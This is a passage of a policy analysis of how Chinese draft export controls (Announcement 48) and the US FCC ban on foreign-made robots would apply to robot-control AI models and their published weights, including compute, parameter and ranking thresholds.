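How much the developer loses by publishing the weights depends on how well it could have spotted misuse. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the vendor of a closed model could reliably tell attackers from defenders when both search software for weaknesses. Robots present a similar problem, because an instruction to pick up a knife is normal in a kitchen. Camera images would help, but to find the rare dangerous customer, the company would also have to closely watch its other customers at home.

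A company can let a robot model run locally without publishing its weights. Google's On-Device 2 runs on the robot's own computer, but only selected testers can get it. Google doesn't see each movement the robot makes, but it still knows who has the model. This suits a hospital that trusts Google and wants to keep its pictures private, but a laboratory that Google hasn't selected can't get the model.

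### Injuries and crimes

Evidence of actual harm would help settle the marginal risk more than any of these arguments, but the research described here provides none. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues staged their hazards with dolls, a mannequin and other substitutes, and Reuters wrote about military plans and purchases. None of them traces an injury or a crime to a published robot model, but they weren't looking for such cases, so this doesn't show that none have occurred.

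After an accident, an investigator would have difficulty finding out which policy the robot was running, whether somebody had fine-tuned it, and whether the policy, the controller or a worn joint caused the movement. A vendor's server may have a record of every instruction, but a robot that runs a downloaded policy has only the records its owner chose to keep. Accident reports that named the policy and its version would make it possible to compare the actual harm done by published and closed models.

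## Chinese and American government limits on models and robots

Governments, as well as developers, can decide whether outsiders may use a robot model. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the weights of its most powerful AI models. Three months earlier the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had banned new foreign-made advanced robots. Neither measure does much to stop people publishing or downloading robot weights, because most robot models are far too small to meet the main Chinese thresholds and the American ban covers machines. The exceptions are mainly on the Chinese side.

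### Announcement 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The list already covered some AI, though. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

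On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 entries to the technology export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that companies could no longer export and 17 that would need a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. As of early December, the ministries do not seem to have published a final version, so the bans and licence requirements are still proposals.

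One part took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue replaces the draft, a company has to register with the commerce ministry before it exports any technology on the list. It must do so in four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example.
3. The technology's owner, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party.
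4. The ministry specifies some other case.

A company registering an export names the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and the expected price, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The company itself has to judge whether its technology is on the list. The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Registering is not a request for permission. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry wants better information before it decides what to license, and knows of no earlier revision that required registration.

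The third situation matters to start-ups. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. A robotics company that holds listed technology would now have to register before a foreign buyer took control.

### The three thresholds

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of certain large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for training or running the models faster. The requirement would apply to any model that meets at least one of three conditions.

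The first condition is that training used at least $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer makes. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached this threshold by 20 October. The most any had used was about $2 \times 10^{25}$, a fifth of the threshold.

The second threshold is 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed it, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In July, 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) put Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and called it the largest open-source model in the world.

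A model can pass the second threshold, for size, while staying well below the first, for training operations, because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. The number of training operations depends on the parameters in use, but the size threshold counts all of them. For example, training a model that has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time on 35 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data) would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The draft would cover that model only because of its size. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory can avoid a size test by designing its next model to fall just under the limit.

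The third condition is "global leading capability", which a note in the draft explains as ranking in the world's top ten. The ranking may come from mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms, and may cover overall performance, a specialised ability, how often people use the model, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries name no ranking body. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) specifies that the condition applies to the model's rank at the time of export.

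### Is "important data" a further condition?

The Straits Times says the licence requirement applies to models that are trained on "important data" and have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a huge model trained on ordinary web text would not need a licence to be exported from China.

The reading is almost certainly wrong. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the draft annex, treat training data as a separate entry whose exclusions do not apply to the entry on core technology. Akin also lists the two separately, as does *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A model of any size would need a licence if it was trained on important data, and passing a threshold would also be enough on its own to require one.

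China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft excludes a model if the data are lawfully public. It also excludes a model if important data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data, provided the developer takes the necessary security measures, the model does not reproduce the important data, and those data do not substantially improve core research in the field concerned. A model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not be exported at all.

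### Would the draft cover robot models?

Akin's summary of the 23 AI entries lists none specifically for robots. A general entry could still cover a robot model, so each general entry is worth checking against a typical Chinese robot-control model with 4 billion parameters.

| Ground for control | Condition | Policy with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | $10^{26}$ or more | Far below |
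| Parameters | 2 trillion or more | 500 times too small |
| Ranking | World top ten | Possible |
| Important data | More than the excluded uses | Depends on the recordings |
| Agent technology | Several technical thresholds | Unlikely, but possible for a separate planning model |

The first row follows from a common rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to calculate the model's output and four to calculate how to correct it. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is $C \approx 6ND$, so a policy with 4 billion parameters reaches the threshold at

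$$D \approx \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 4 \times 10^{9}} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ tokens}$$

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, less than a hundredth of that. Training OpenVLA took 21,500 chip-hours on A100s. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 1/4,000 of the threshold. This excludes the earlier training of the language model inside OpenVLA, but that model was also small.

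Size gives the same answer. Even Tencent's Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, with about 30 billion parameters, would have to be 67 times larger.

#### The ranking test

Robot developers have much more reason to worry about the ranking condition. Alibaba's RobotManip led its track on the public RoboChallenge leaderboard, and RobotWorld came first on two benchmarks for world models. If manipulating objects counts as a specialised ability and RoboChallenge counts as a mainstream testing organisation, RobotManip met the condition in June.

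A model can also reach the top ten more easily when few compete. RoboArena's 2025 study ranked only seven policies, so all of them were in the top ten regardless of how well they worked. A rule meant for the world's best language models could therefore cover mediocre robot policies.

The ministries probably didn't intend that. The entry is for "large models", and officials could decide that a policy with 4 billion parameters isn't one, although Chinese companies often use the term for models of that size. They could also refuse to count small academic leaderboards. But exporters first have to judge for themselves whether the entry applies, and until the ministries publish a list of recognised rankings, a cautious company with a high score has reason to register.

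#### Robot recordings as important data

The entry on important data is relevant to robots because it has no minimum size. A robot that folds towels in a rented flat is unlikely to record anything sensitive, but one that inspects a power station or works in a defence factory records the building's layout and equipment. A policy trained on thousands of hours of such video could easily exceed the 0.1% threshold, and its weights might then need a licence even if the video never left China.

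The entry poses little risk to Tencent, which recorded its data inside a cage of motion-capture cameras. It is more of a problem for companies that plan to learn from their customers' robots at work, as Physical Intelligence does in the United States.

#### Agents in sensitive settings

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, have their own entries in the draft. It would bar companies from exporting high-performance agents for use in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. Companies would also need a licence to export technology above certain thresholds that plans tasks, coordinates several agents, uses software tools or makes strategic decisions. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the thresholds include how deeply the agent can carry out a task and how often it succeeds.

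These entries poorly fit a policy such as RobotManip, which doesn't use software tools or coordinate other agents. They better fit a planning model, such as the larger language model that can direct Alibaba's RobotNav. If a company sold RobotNav and that planner together to a foreign army for patrols, the ban on agents in sensitive settings would be the obvious rule to check, and the planner would be more likely than RobotNav to fall under it.

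### Publishing weights under the draft

In answers to journalists reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says the controls would not cover technology that has entered the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. For technology that a developer is about to release as open source, it promises automatic licences, so an export can go ahead almost as soon as the company reports it.

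RobotManip shows how the rules might apply. Alibaba published the method in its technical report, so foreign engineers may copy the 80-place movement format without permission, but it has not published the weights. If it did, and if RobotManip's ranking put it on the list, Alibaba would have to register now, or get an automatic licence under the final rules. Once people could download the file, it would be in the public domain and later copies would need neither. Alibaba would have to repeat the process for the next version of the model.

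The registration form asks for details of exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases, where the developer has no contract with the people who download the file.

Akin explains that automatic licences would help only with restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The ministry hasn't published all the details. Quick approval would be better than an ordinary licence application, but it would still give officials a record of each release and perhaps a chance to object. According to ChinaTalk, laboratories have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

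#### Selling access, or a robot with the model inside

The ministry treats installing a restricted model on computers abroad as an export, although a company that uses its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Foreign customers may use the model through an online interface, an app or a website without any export taking place.

The ministry also leaves out "lightweight" installation on a user's device, which could help manufacturers that ship robots with a policy on board. Akin reports that the ministry also said it does not control products made with the listed technologies, which could help them too. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the "lightweight" label, since the ministry hasn't defined it. A compressed copy of a large language model on a phone is clearly lightweight, but a robot may carry the complete original policy, because the whole model was small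 enough to fit. An owner who can copy that file gets everything a download would have provided.

### The reasons behind the draft, and which of them apply to robots

The ministry's main stated reason is cyber misuse. It is concerned about AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, and about such tools reaching "non-state actors or malicious entities", as translated in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft would ban exports of that technology and require licences for advanced tools that find weaknesses in software.

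Open weights make this concern harder to address. Someone who downloads a strong language model can train away its refusals and run many copies unseen on rented computers. Attacking a network requires no other machinery. Governments now seem more worried about the strongest models, so the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 may not apply to those models.

None of this is a good reason to control a robot policy, which produces gripper positions rather than computer code. Many policies contain a language model, but it is usually a small one that anyone can already download separately. Xiaomi's policy, for example, was built on a Qwen model, so publishing it gave hackers nothing they couldn't get from that model.

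Cyber misuse doesn't fully explain the thresholds for large models either. ChinaTalk places them among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, a reason that would also apply to robots. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which China holds a growing edge, and robotics could be another. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, describes the draft in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* as a possible response to Western sovereignty requirements on AI, robotics and telecommunications. The ministries update the catalogue regularly and could add an entry for robot models later. That would conflict with the government's support for open-source AI, but the present draft already does to some extent, which is the reason for the automatic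 licences.

#### Qwen4-Max

In November 2026, a month after the announcement, Alibaba kept its new language model Qwen4-Max closed. The timing suggests a connection. The draft favours closed models in one respect, because a company can serve foreigners through an online interface without a licence. Alibaba had also said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the threshold.

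But Alibaba also had commercial reasons, and it had kept earlier Max models closed, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025. Other Chinese developers kept publishing weights. In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that the state-owned operator China Telecom had released the weights of a language model with 285 billion parameters, a seventh of the size threshold.

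The draft explains even less about why Alibaba is withholding its robot models. By August, the company had already written that it had no plan to release RobotManip and RobotNav. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting large AI companies by July, so Alibaba may have known that rules were coming. But if it had been withholding small models because of the coming controls, it would probably not have published its driving model, Qwen-Drive, in September.

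The draft could affect robot developers outside China through the backbone models they build on. Xiaomi built on a published Qwen model, and Nvidia used the same architecture in GR00T 1.7. The published versions would stay free of controls, and small successors would fall below both numerical thresholds. A small model could still be controlled if it became one of the ten most popular, but it would normally have to be public before enough people used it. The more likely loss is indirect, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. If the best Chinese models stay closed, only their owners will be able to do this without restrictions.

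### The American ban on foreign-made robots

The FCC can keep robots off the American market because manufacturers need its authorisation to sell radio equipment in the United States, and nearly all robots have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile connection. Its July 2026 ban applies to new foreign-made advanced robots, so it affects allies such as Japan and Germany, which are large robot producers, as well as China.

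The FCC usually imposes this kind of ban through its Covered List. Under laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2021, the FCC lists equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it cannot authorise new equipment on the list. The FCC can add an entry without a new law. Manufacturers can challenge an entry in court, and the FCC has to change it if the security agencies withdraw their finding.

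The FCC added foreign-made drones to the list in December 2025. Owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security could exempt particular drones. If the robot ban follows this pattern, a university can keep its Unitree humanoid and buy another of the same model, but it can't buy the model that Unitree releases next year unless that model gets an exemption.

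The FCC used its authority over equipment widely that summer. An August list of foreign trade measures in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026) includes an FCC measure to protect the communications supply chain through equipment authorisation and a plan to restrict new Chinese data-centre equipment.

China also restricts exports of machines. On 5 August it tightened its review of exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, describes this as a countermeasure to American actions. In October, Akin reports, China added controls on drone-related goods and did not limit them to one country.

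#### Does the ban cover software or downloaded weights?

Model weights need no FCC authorisation because they are not radio equipment. An American laboratory can download Tencent's robot-control policy and run it on an American robot arm, or on a foreign one it already owns.

The FCC could perhaps add Chinese robot policies to its list, which has already included software: the antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky. It might then refuse to authorise a new robot that came with such a policy installed, but a laboratory could still download the same policy afterwards.

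The United States could restrict robot software more directly, as it has done with software for cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department barred automated-driving software with links to China or Russia from connected cars, beginning with the 2027 model year. It exempted open-source software, which it defined as software whose complete human-readable source code is available. Weights aren't human-readable, and most developers of open-weight robot models withhold some of what they used to make them. If the department used the same definition in a rule for robots, an American manufacturer might be unable to sell a robot that uses Tencent's weights, even though Tencent lets anyone use them commercially.

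### American policy on open models

American policy has so far favoured publishing weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a supportive environment for open models and leaves developers to decide whether to release their models.

As a general principle, American export controls also exempt published technology, and China has proposed a similar exclusion for the public domain. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced licence requirements for the weights of the most powerful closed models, with the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations that China chose later. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

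In June 2026 the US government showed it was willing to restrict a model before general release. The Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The government then approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and later lifted the restrictions on foreign nationals.

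That order was stricter than the Chinese draft in one respect, because it restricted foreigners' use of a model whose weights they never received. The Chinese draft would not restrict the same use through an online interface. But both models were closed, and the reasons again concerned cyber capabilities, so the order is weak evidence of how the department would treat a robot model. It does not prevent Nvidia from publishing GR00T 2, and an administration that wants American open models to lead has a reason to welcome the release.

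The robot ban may reduce what American researchers can do with published weights. A model works best on the robots it has learned to control, and some models, including LingBot-VLA 2.0 and GR00T 2, were trained partly on data from Chinese robots. As Chinese manufacturers replace the robots that the FCC has already authorised, American laboratories will have to find other robots, which will probably cost more, and record new data to fine-tune the same free weights.
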